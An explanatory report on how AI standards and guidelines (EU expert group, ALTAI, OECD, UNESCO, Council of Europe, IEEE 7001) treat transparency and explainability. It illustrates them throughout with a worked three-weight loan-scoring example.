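# Explainability and transparency in AI standards: explaining outputs and documenting systems

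## Explaining an output and documenting a system

Standards and laws on artificial intelligence (AI) use the word "transparency" for two activities, documentation and explanation. Documentation means recording what a system is for, how its developers built it, what data they used, how often it makes mistakes and where it works badly. Explanation means giving a reason why the system returned a particular output, such as a score, a decision or a paragraph of text, for a given input. Both fit the broadest sense of transparency, which is giving the people concerned appropriate information about an AI system.

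"Explainability" usually means the property that makes explanation possible, but usage is not settled. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four published definitions of an explanation and finds none that applies everywhere. One requires an explanation to make its audience understand, while another requires it only to contribute to understanding. A letter that gives a refused borrower only a partial understanding of the decision would meet the second definition but not the first.

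### One refusal, explained

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a formula that its software has fitted to past loans:

score = 0.04 × income + 0.10 × savings − 0.8 × late payments

Income and savings are in thousands, and the lender approves any application that scores 2.0 or more. An applicant with an income of 50, savings of 4 and two late payments scores 2.0 + 0.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, so the lender turns her down. The average applicant, with an income of 55, savings of 10 and 0.5 late payments, scores 2.2 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 2.8.

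She asks why. One answer splits the gap of 2.0 between her score and the average into a contribution from each feature (an input such as income). A feature's contribution is her value minus the average applicant's value, multiplied by the feature's weight in the formula.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.04 | 50 | 55 | −0.2 |
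| Savings | 0.10 | 4 | 10 | −0.6 |
| Late payments | −0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | | −2.0 |

Late payments account for more than half of the gap and income for a tenth of it. The parts add up to the whole gap because the formula is a sum. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* derives the general rule for linear models. A feature's contribution is its weight times the amount left after subtracting its average value from its actual value, and the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

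A model's output is harder to explain when its features interact. If late payments counted for more when savings were low, the effect of replacing an applicant's two late payments with the average of 0.5 would depend on whether her savings had already been replaced with the average. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide winnings among cooperating players, handles this by taking a weighted average of a feature's effect over every combination of the other features. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so in practice programs only sample them.

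The answer also depends on the comparison group, so two different answers can both be correct. A group with an average income of 50, savings of 4 and 0.5 late payments scores 2.0. Compared with that group, her late payments account for the whole shortfall of 1.2, and her savings for none of it.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions. In their loan example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant in this report's example is 1.2 points short of the 2.0 needed for approval. Each extra thousand in savings adds 0.10, so savings of 16 instead of 4 would have been enough. So would an income of 80, or savings of 8 with one fewer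 late payment.

For Wachter and colleagues, the ideal counterfactual is the smallest change that flips the result. What counts as smallest depends on how one weighs a thousand in savings against a thousand in income or a missed payment, and they recommend giving several counterfactuals. They intended these to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. If the lender had overlooked an account holding 12,000, the applicant could see from the savings counterfactual that the mistake had decided her case. The table of contributions is less help with her next application, because the late payments that counted most against her are in the past.

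Both answers are local explanations, meaning they explain one output. A global explanation describes how the model generally turns inputs into outputs, and here the three weights provide it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021) calls such models self-interpretable, because a person can read the model itself as the global explanation, then put one applicant's figures through it to get a local one.

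Many models are too large to read in this way, so developers use post-hoc explanations, which they produce after training, usually with separate software. Often the software needs no access to the model's interior. It feeds in altered applications and works from the scores that come back. A counterfactual search can run like this, and so can the sampling version of the Shapley calculation. The categories overlap. *Methods Overview*, a chapter from the same textbook, points out that the contributions of a linear formula are already Shapley values, which most people would class as a post-hoc method. The reliability of these methods for complicated models is disputed, and Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want providers to attach instructions for reading the explanations.

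### The same system, documented

The applicant now knows why she scored 0.8, but she needs documentation to judge whether the formula is any good and whether the lender should use it on people like her.

A reasonable file on this system would begin with its purpose, perhaps stating that the formula is for personal loans and not mortgages. It would describe the training data, including which years and regions the past loans came from and what is missing. It would give error rates, such as the share of approved borrowers who failed to repay, both overall and for separate groups. It would state the system's limits, for instance that scores are unreliable for self-employed people whose income varies widely from year to year. Logs would record the figures entered, the version of the formula, the score and the date for each application.

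In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a format for most of this, the model card, which is a one- or two-page record that accompanies a trained model. Its nine sections are model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The proposal mainly emphasizes breaking results down by group and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which the judges noted that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work but missed that it hired Black women for neither. They expect affected people to read model cards and use them in pursuing remedies. Under the proposal, developers need not reveal proprietary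 training techniques, and the training-data section can be minimal where fuller detail is impossible.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes the companion format for data, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The people who create a dataset answer questions about its motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. One question is whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if so, whether it is representative. This question would be awkward for the lender, because it has no repayment data on the applicants it refused.

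Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Its value depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), Liang and colleagues examined a large number of model cards in 2024 and found that the evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete.

Neither format has a place for logs, yet explanations depend on them. A lender that refits its formula every few months cannot explain a refusal from last year without the weights it used then. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose that the operator of such a system either compute counterfactuals when it makes a decision or archive the model.

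### Either one without the other

With a formula this small, documenting the system is nearly enough to explain its outputs. If the lender publishes the three weights and the threshold in its model card, any refused applicant can work out by hand how much each input contributed to her score and what changes would have led to approval. In larger systems, documentation and explanation are separate tasks.

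If the lender replaced the formula with a large neural network and published the code, weights, training data, a model card and a datasheet, an outsider could rerun the refused application and get the same score. She could also check the published error rates, but she still could not say why this application fell below the threshold. According to *Methods Overview*, a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications with non-linear steps between them, and no human can follow the route from input to result. A borrower can understand the formula's 0.10 per thousand of savings, but a single weight among the network's millions has no meaning by itself.

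Publishing the network helps anyone who wants to apply post-hoc methods, and a programmer who has it could search for a counterfactual in the usual way. The published files did not contain an explanation, and someone has to do further work to produce one, but this does not show that a large network cannot be explained.

In the reverse case, a lender keeps its model, data and test results secret but sends each refused applicant one sentence, which may be accurate, such as "With savings of 16,000 you would have got the loan." *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) describes a method that generates such statements for interchangeable credit models by changing inputs and observing outputs, while the model "remains a black box". Phillips and colleagues note that this allows a company to protect its intellectual property. *Stop Explaining Black Box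 Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is more critical of this arrangement, partly because nobody can know in advance which change an applicant would find easiest to make.

She cannot tell from that one sentence who built the model, which loans it was trained on, how often it fails, or whether it treats some groups worse than others. Wachter and colleagues favour counterfactuals but concede that these do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for fairness or racial bias.

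Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations, put together, could expose a system's inner workings. A lender could reveal its secret loan formula this way. Suppose the applicant receives all three counterfactuals given earlier and guesses that the formula is linear. By comparing the counterfactual with savings of 16 thousand to the one with an income of 80 thousand, she can work out that 12 thousand in savings counts as much as 30 thousand in income. From the combined change, she can work out that a late payment cancels out 8 thousand in savings. She can then predict the lender's decision on any applicant.

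### Who writes the standards, and how far they bind

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, and committees of experts draft its standards by consensus. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. The two bodies handle information technology, including AI, through a joint committee, JTC 1, which is why documents such as ISO/IEC 22989 carry both prefixes. JTC 1 has its own procedures, given in ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023).

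The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes its own standards. The European Union recognises three standards bodies: CEN for most subjects, CENELEC for electrical engineering, and ETSI for telecommunications and related technology. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement institute, issues guidance on AI but does not regulate it. NIST published the report by Phillips and colleagues.

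These documents differ a good deal in what they require of a lender. A terminology standard such as ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI concepts and vocabulary, and the lender could adopt every definition without telling its applicants anything. A taxonomy such as ISO/IEC 12792 sorts information into categories, which gives the lender an organized list of what it might disclose. A requirements standard sets conditions that the lender must meet before it can claim to conform, and an auditor can check them.

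The label "technical specification" describes a document's maturity. ISO publishes a technical specification when a subject is still under technical development, or when its members cannot yet agree on a full International Standard. People can use the specification immediately and send comments, and ISO may later turn it into a standard. A technical report carries even less weight because it provides information without setting requirements.

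A technical specification can still contain requirements, because ISO/IEC apply the same drafting rules to specifications as to International Standards. In the 2021 edition of those rules, the verb shows whether a provision is a requirement, a recommendation or a permission (ISO/IEC, 2021). "Shall" makes a requirement, while "should" marks a course that is "preferred but not necessarily required", in the wording of an earlier edition (ISO/IEC, 2004). If a standard provides that lenders "shall" give refused applicants a reason, a lender that gives none does not conform, but it would conform if the verb were "should".

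None of these documents is law by itself. A lender follows them by choice, because a contract requires it, or because legislation refers to them. The EU has a formal way for legislation to do this, called harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has cited a European standard in the Official Journal, a lender that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, though a lender may also prove compliance another way. According to the Norwegian training course *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024), CEN and CENELEC write their standards under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, and an annex, usually labelled ZA, links the text to the relevant directive or regulation. In the EU, a sentence with "shall" in a harmonised standard is much closer to a legal duty on the lender than the same sentence in a NIST report, where it would be advice.

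## The EU expert group's three-part transparency and the international principles

In 2018 the European Commission asked a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines. The group's 52 members published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines are voluntary, though a recital (an introductory passage) in the EU's AI Act repeats their account of transparency.

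Transparency is one of the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which also include human oversight, privacy and accountability. It applies to the data, the system and the business model behind it, and has three parts: traceability, explainability and communication. Both documenting a system and explaining its outputs therefore count as transparency.

### What each part demands

Traceability is a duty to keep records. Developers should document, as well as they can, the datasets and processes that lead to a system's decisions, including how they gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms they used. They should also record the decisions, so that someone can later find out why one was wrong and prevent the same mistake. In the loan example, the lender would keep a description of the past loans used to build its formula and a log entry for each application.

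Explainability covers both a system's technical processes and the human decisions around it. On the technical side, people should be able to understand and trace the system's decisions. Anyone whose life a system significantly affects should be able to demand a timely explanation of how it makes decisions, suited to their expertise, whether they are a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The group accepts that developers may have to give up some accuracy to make a system easier to explain, or make it harder to explain to gain accuracy.

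On the human side, the organisation should be able to explain how far the system shapes its decisions, why the designers built it as they did, and why the organisation uses it. None of this concerns a particular output. A lender could explain why it set the threshold at 2.0, or why it replaced its loan officers' judgement with a formula, before anyone had applied. Some of this material could go in a model card. The group uses traceability to mean having the records and explainability to mean making the system and its use understandable to someone, so its distinction differs from the one between documenting a system and explaining an output.

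Under the communication part, people have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, and the system must not present itself as a person. Where fundamental rights require it, people should be able to choose to deal with a human instead. The organisation should also tell practitioners and end-users what the system can and cannot do, in a way that suits the use. This may include its level of accuracy.

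### From the draft to the final text

Transparency had a much smaller place in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), where it took up one paragraph and came last in an alphabetical list of ten requirements. The group described it as reducing "information asymmetry" and called explainability "a form of transparency". Explainability meant being able to describe, inspect and reproduce a system's mechanisms for deciding and learning, and to say where its data came from. The final text deals with the origin of data mainly under traceability.

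| | December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | One of several optional technical methods | Part of the transparency requirement |
| Explainability | A form of transparency, covering mechanisms and the origin of data | Part of the transparency requirement, covering technical processes and related human decisions |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | A separate concern about "covert AI systems" | Part of the transparency requirement, under communication |
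| When nobody can explain an output | No fallback in the principle of explicability | Other measures may take the place of an explanation |

The change to traceability matters most for documentation. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI listed traceability among methods that it did not mean as mandatory. The group wrote that records can show how a decision came about, but not always why the system reached it. The same list had a separate entry for explanation, which called explaining neural networks an open challenge. The final text makes record-keeping part of the requirement, and its paragraph on traceability omits the caveat about what records can show.

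The draft was stricter than the final text in one respect. Under the draft, whenever a system has a significant impact on people's lives, laypeople should be able to understand the causality of the decision-making process and how the organisation has implemented it. The final text entitles them to demand a suitable explanation. A lender whose good-faith explanation still left an applicant confused would satisfy the final wording more easily than the draft's.

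### Explicability and its fallback

Above the seven requirements the group placed four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The last word came from the AI4People project, in which Luciano Floridi and colleagues added a fifth principle to four that they had taken from medical ethics. As a footnote in the draft explains, they used "explicability" to combine intelligibility with explainability, and so to capture the need for both transparency and accountability. (ETSI uses the same word differently, for the property of an action that people can account for it or understand it.)

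In the draft, the group gave the principle the motto "Operate transparently" and tied it to informed consent. In the final version, it called for transparent processes, openness from organisations about a system's capabilities and purpose, and decisions that are explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect directly or indirectly. The group reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information.

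The group then concedes that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced an output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. For these "black box" systems, it proposes other measures, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how much harm a wrong output would do. In the group's example, a bad shopping recommendation raises little concern, while a system that assesses prisoners for parole raises a great deal.

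Under the transparency requirement, an organisation is supposed to provide traceability, explainability and communication together, and the group notes that traceability makes explanation easier. Under the fallback, however, traceability and communication can replace an explanation of an output, so a lender that cannot explain its refusals may rely on records and disclosure. The fallback does not allow a lender to stop keeping records because its explanations are excellent. Auditability, the remaining substitute, belongs to a different requirement, accountability.

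For the applicant, these are poor substitutes for an explanation. Suppose the lender uses a neural network and doesn't explain its refusals. The records might show that the lender entered her savings wrongly, and she could ask for a correction. An auditor might find that the network refuses one group of applicants more often than another with the same repayment record. She might learn from a notice about accuracy how often the network turns down people who would have repaid. She still would not know which of her circumstances led to the refusal or what she could change. She could contest the facts and the system, but not argue that the network had given her late payments too much weight.

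The number of lenders that could use the fallback depends on what "not possible" means. On a strict reading, few would qualify, because software can find counterfactuals even for an opaque credit model. But a counterfactual does not show how much each input contributed, and the methods that estimate this are less reliable for complicated models, so a lender could argue that it has no trustworthy explanation to give.

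The principle contains no test for deciding this and does not assign the decision to anyone. It also does not address a lender that chose a neural network when a readable formula would have worked about as well. Still, the fallback applies when an explanation is impossible, and the group did not extend it to explanations that are merely expensive or inconvenient, which favours treating it as a last resort.

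### What the refused applicant would receive

With the three-weight formula, the lender never needs the fallback because it can explain every score. If the lender followed the guidelines, the applicant could ask for an explanation and should get a prompt answer in plain language. The group doesn't prescribe a form for the explanation, so the lender could send her either the table of contributions or a counterfactual. She could also find out whether a loan officer can overrule the score, why the formula uses these three inputs, and why the lender relies on a formula.

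An applicant would not necessarily see the records, since traceability only requires the lender to keep them. The lender should tell its practitioners and end-users about the system's accuracy and limits, and an applicant who enters her own figures on the lender's website would count as an end-user.

The main gap is that she has to ask for the explanation, so she has to know that an AI system scored her. The right to know in the communication part concerns people who interact with a system. This clearly covers a chatbot on the lender's website, but it is less clear whether it covers software that scores a paper form in a back office.

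### The questions in the 2020 self-assessment list

The guidelines included a trial checklist, which organisations tested between June and December 2019. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the revised version as the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), which developers and deployers use to assess themselves.

The main question in the traceability part is whether the organisation has measures in place to address traceability over the system's whole lifecycle. Five follow-up questions cover whether the organisation can trace which data the system used for a certain decision, and which model or rules led to it, whether it logs decisions adequately, and whether it continuously assesses the quality of the inputs and of the outputs.

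The only two questions on explainability are whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users and whether it continuously surveys users to see if they understand. The second is stricter than anything in the 2019 text, because a lender that had sent out explanations would still have to answer no if it never checked whether anyone understood them.

Under communication, the group asks whether people know they are talking to a machine, such as a chatbot or "robo-lawyer". It also asks whether users can learn the purpose, criteria and limitations of the system's decisions. Follow-up questions cover benefits, error rates and risks, and training material for users.

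In the 2019 guidelines, explainability covered technical processes and related human decisions. ALTAI keeps the technical processes, drops the human decisions, and adds the reasoning behind the system's own decisions or predictions. Neither of its explainability questions addresses design choices or the reasons for deployment, so a lender could answer both without considering why it uses the formula.

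The group also changed a word in the fallback. The guidelines described traceability, auditability and communication as other "explicability" measures, which fit because explicability was the broader principle, but ALTAI calls them other "explainability measures". By that wording, a lender that logs its decisions and publishes its error rates has taken explainability measures even if it explains none of its decisions. The change may be a slip, since the two words are easy to confuse, but it blurs the guidelines' distinction between them.

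The word "users" creates a further problem for the applicant. In its introduction to the explainability questions, the High-Level Expert Group on AI writes that those directly and indirectly affected must, as far as possible, receive and understand an explanation so that they can contest decisions. But both questions are about users, whom the group distinguishes elsewhere in ALTAI from "subjects", the people a system affects. If a loan officer operates the software, the lender could explain each score to the officer, survey the officer's understanding, and answer yes to both questions without giving the applicant any explanation.

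### The OECD principle

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the 38-country Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its current version dates from 3 May 2024. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to carry it out.

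One of its five principles is titled "Transparency and explainability", but the text under that title does not use the word "explainability". In that text, explanation is one kind of disclosure and so part of transparency. The principle commits AI actors, the organisations and individuals who play an active role in a system's lifecycle, to "transparency and responsible disclosure", and gives four purposes for the information they should provide. The information should foster a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations, and make people aware when they are interacting with one. Where "feasible and useful", it should plainly describe the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, so that the people affected can understand it. It should also enable people harmed by an output to challenge it.

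The OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, separates transparency and explainability again. Transparency there means disclosing when AI is in use and enabling people to understand how a system is built and trained and how it operates. It does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets. Explainability means enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. Whether the OECD treats explanation as part of transparency therefore depends on whether one reads the principle's title, its wording or the commentary, though the wording should carry the most weight.

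The EU group treats traceability as part of transparency, but the OECD's 2024 revision expanded its text on traceability and moved it to the accountability principle. The lender's logs would therefore fall under transparency in the EU guidelines and accountability in the OECD principles.

The words "feasible and useful" give a lender with an opaque model some room to refuse an explanation, and the principle lists no substitutes for one, as the EU fallback does. But the OECD did not attach that qualifier to the fourth purpose, so a lender that found it infeasible to explain an output would still owe the applicant enough information to challenge it, subject to the general limits of context and the state of the art.

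The commentary warns that making a system explainable can reduce its accuracy, because developers may have to cut the number of variables to a set that people can grasp, and that the extra cost may burden small firms most. It also suggests that an explanation could include the main factors in a decision, or why similar-looking cases came out differently. The applicant might ask why her neighbour, who has the same income and the same two late payments, got a loan. The lender could answer that the neighbour has savings of 16, which brings his score to exactly 2.0.

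### The UNESCO Recommendation

All 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, according to the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The recommendation is not binding, but the Polish National Commission for UNESCO notes that member states must report regularly on how they implement it.

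UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* also puts transparency and explainability under one heading and calls them closely related. Transparency means giving appropriate information to the people it is meant for, and may include insight into the factors behind a specific decision. Explainability means making outcomes intelligible, and extends to the inputs, the outputs and how each building block of an algorithm contributes to the result. The definitions overlap, since insight into the factors behind a decision would fit either.

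UNESCO says that when a system affects someone in a way that is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk, a meaningful explanation should accompany the decision "in order for the outcome to be considered transparent". A lender that published its network, training data and error rates but gave no reason for refusing a loan would fail this condition, though it might have met the EU fallback.

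It is debatable whether the condition covers loan decisions. A lender could argue that a refusal is reversible because the applicant can apply again next month, but an applicant who lost a house purchase because of it is unlikely to agree.

UNESCO also says that people should be told whenever AI informs a decision, even if they do not interact with the system, and should be able to request explanatory information. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should be able to see the reasons and put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. UNESCO also goes further than the OECD on disclosure, saying that transparency may require an organisation to share code or datasets where there is a serious threat to human rights.

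### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It would bind the states that ratify it once it enters into force. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members, according to the law journal eucrim. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 but is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. After Albania signed, the Dutch government's treaty database listed no date of entry into force for the EU (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

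Article 8 of the convention requires states to ensure adequate transparency and oversight but does not mention explainability. The term appears in the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), which accompanies the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. The report describes explainability and interpretability as two important aspects of transparency. Explainability is the capacity to give understandable explanations of why a system produced an output, as far as this is technically feasible. Interpretability is the ability to understand how the system makes its predictions or decisions.

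Transparency also covers documentation. The drafters list records of where data came from, how developers trained the system and what they did to reduce risks, all intended to help people understand how the system reaches its outputs. They accept that even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it reached a result, and they treat transparency as a matter of degree in such cases. States must also balance transparency against interests such as privacy and trade secrets.

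The drafters consider explanation particularly important in sensitive fields, including finance. They suggest that transparency there could mean listing the factors that a system takes into account. The lender's list would read "income, savings, late payments", and it would be the same for every applicant, including those it approved. She would learn which factors the formula uses, but not why she fell short.

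If her lender is a private company, she might not get even that. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must address the risks, but it can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. It must declare which it has chosen. In a country that relied on voluntary measures, the convention would not require a private bank to explain a refusal.

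## IEEE 7001: explainability as the transparency that non-experts can use

The EU group, the OECD and UNESCO leave organisations to judge how much transparency is enough. IEEE 7001, the *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, is an attempt to make transparency something an assessor can test. IEEE approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022), and the text is free to read.

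The standard covers any system that can make decisions itself in response to some input. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes the draft, lists loan recommendation systems, self-driving vehicles and care robots among its examples. The standard's statement of purpose includes the example of a credit-scoring system whose mistaken recommendation gets someone's loan application rejected. The statement's general principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did.

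### Two definitions, divided by audience

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction that are meaningful to the recipient. Winfield and colleagues chose "honest" to rule out false or deceptive information. The drafters later changed the word to "truthful", and *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes that version. Schor and colleagues worked from an August 2021 draft and report no significant changes relevant to their study in the published text. "Truthful" is the better word because a lender can honestly pass on an explanation that is wrong.

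The draft that Winfield and colleagues describe defines explainability as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making processes are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". They call it a subset of transparency because it is the transparency that non-experts can use. They consider both definitions workable for this standard but doubt that anyone could write a definition that everybody would accept.

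The difference between the two terms therefore depends on who receives the information. Suppose one of the lender's engineers reads in a log that late payments account for 1.2 of the gap between the applicant's score and the average. This gives the engineer a reason for a particular output, but it doesn't add to explainability in this sense, because engineers are experts. A plain leaflet saying that the formula uses income, savings and late payments does add to explainability, although it doesn't explain why any particular applicant was refused. The EU group did not separate the terms by audience. It made explainability one of three parts of transparency and included explanations for regulators and researchers.

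For non-experts, explainability and transparency are defined in nearly the same way, because transparency already has to take a form that is meaningful to its recipient. Winfield and colleagues use the two words interchangeably when they discuss users, but they caution that explaining a system's actions does not necessarily make them completely transparent.

### Five groups, each with its own scale

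The working group identified five stakeholder groups. Users and the general public, including bystanders, are the non-experts. Safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses are the experts. Each group has a separate scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable), and a high level for one group does not imply a high level for another. Each level from 1 upwards describes a property, and the assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has it.

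Level 1 describes what well-designed systems already offered when the working group was writing, or could easily offer. The higher levels go beyond that, and a few require techniques that researchers were still developing. Winfield and colleagues explain that the group meant the standard to stretch designers.

For the general public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine, and later levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers start with documents showing how the designers tested the system, and at higher levels they may need the source code, the test materials and details of where the training data came from. Lawyers and expert witnesses can draw on evidence about the company, such as its quality management and whether it has assessed the ethical risks of its product. Nearly all of this is documentation, while the levels that require a reason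 for a particular action are in the scales for users and accident investigators.

### What the refused applicant would receive

The drafters seem to have counted loan applicants as users. According to Schor and colleagues, users in the standard include people who interact only briefly with a system, and one of the standard's example scenarios involves a loan company that wants to explain its decision-making better to applicants.

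The table combines Winfield and colleagues' robot version of the user levels with the more general wording that Schor and colleagues quote. The last column applies the levels to the three-weight formula.

| Level | What the system must offer users | What the applicant might receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | A refusal |
| 1 | A manual, or other accessible information with scenarios and general principles | A leaflet saying that late payments lower the score and savings raise it |
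| 2 | An interactive simulation or training material | An online tool with sample applications to try |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | "Your late payments did most to lower your score" |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | An answer to "What if I had savings of 16,000?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A commentary that changes as she fills in the form |

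At level 1, the lender has to describe in general terms how its system works, which it can do without publishing the weights. The applicant might learn that late payments count against her, but not how much savings would make up for them.

Level 2 could give her more than its wording suggests. If the online tool ran the lender's real formula, she could enter her own figures and raise her savings until the refusal turned into an approval at 16, finding a counterfactual by hand. But a tool with a few scripted examples would also be interactive training material, and she would learn nothing about her own case from it. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), a review by the European Commission's research service, treats the first two levels as documentation and training, and places the higher levels in explainable AI.

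The lender does not have to explain an individual decision until level 3. That level requires only a brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity, so the lender could give either the largest contribution or a counterfactual. The requirement suits a robot whose owner has just seen it do something unexpected. A lender's software may have scored hundreds of other people by the time the applicant opens her letter, so the function would help her only if the lender tied it to her application.

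At level 4 she chooses the questions. If she asks what would happen with savings of 10, the score is 1.4 and she is refused again. Without a ready-made counterfactual, she has to find a successful change herself, but she can limit her questions to changes she could make.

According to Winfield and colleagues, Levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021. A chatbot can now answer such questions fluently, but an answer that misstates the cause of the decision fails the definition's requirement of truthfulness.

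The user levels are not cumulative, so a lender may offer the level 3 function without writing the leaflet. Schor and colleagues report that, in the standard's credit-scoring scenario, the drafters recommend levels 1 to 3 for users and leave out 4 and 5. A lender that followed the recommendation would tell the applicant why she was refused, but would not have to let her test what she could do about it. But the scenario is only an illustration, and a lender that provided only the leaflet would not break any rule.

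### What accident investigators can recover

The investigators' levels do build on one another. In Winfield and colleagues' version for robots, level 1 is a recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of what the robot sensed, what commands it received and how it moved. At level 3 the log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions. The reasons for those decisions appear only at level 4, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log.

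The gap between levels 2 and 4 matters in practice. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars whose data recorders gave investigators evidence of what had gone wrong but not why. In the loan case, a log of inputs and outputs would contain an income of 50, savings of 4, two late payments and a refusal. An investigator who had the formula could work out the reason for the refusal from this log, but if the system were a neural network, rerunning it on the same inputs would not reveal the reason.

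Level 3 assumes that a logging standard exists, but in 2021 there was none for robots in general. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of one for robots that interact with people. The recorder it describes has a field for each decision and the reason for it, but that field is optional, as are the fields for sensors and motors. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest entries. A lender would have to change that, because an applicant may challenge a refusal months later.

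The 2022 draft also connects the two scales. A robot could consult its recorder to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", so one log might serve both the investigator and the user. According to a footnote, this would break the draft's own principle that the recorder should only receive data and never affect the robot's operation.

The working group behind IEEE 7001 debated whether a log is transparent on its own or whether readers also need the context that an explanation provides. Winfield and colleagues point out that a system generating this context is interpreting its own behaviour and may introduce errors or bias. They also ask whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand what it does. They leave both questions open.

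The definition partly resolves the question about logs, since it requires a form that is meaningful to the stakeholder. A row of figures would mean little to the applicant, so she needs the context. An investigator may be able to read the row without help, and may prefer it without commentary from the system under investigation.

Soler Garrido and colleagues scored an October 2021 draft of the standard against the proposed EU AI Act. They gave it 0.75 out of 1 for its coverage of the record-keeping requirements, but only 0.22 for transparency and information for users, mainly because it covered few of the specific items that the proposal required in instructions for use.

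### The robot bear and the hospital cleaner

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the standard with two fictional examples. In the first, they assess a finished product called RoboTED, a robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes, an internet-based chatbot, and arms and legs that let it shuffle about. In the second, a company called nextVac uses the standard to specify how transparent its cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes should be before the robot is designed.

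| Stakeholder group | Levels RoboTED achieves | Levels nextVac specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| General public | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

Both products reach only level 2 for users, so neither has to answer "why" or "what if" questions. Both are also below level 4 for investigators. If the bear or the cleaner did something strange, neither its owner nor an investigator could be sure of finding out why.

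nextVac gives a justification. Its robot will have only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds will indicate, and it will not learn. That seems fair for a vacuum cleaner. A lender might try the same argument, since its system has only two behaviours, approving and refusing, but a small number of possible outputs does not make any of them easy to understand. The applicant can see that the system refused her, and she wants to know why it did not approve her instead.

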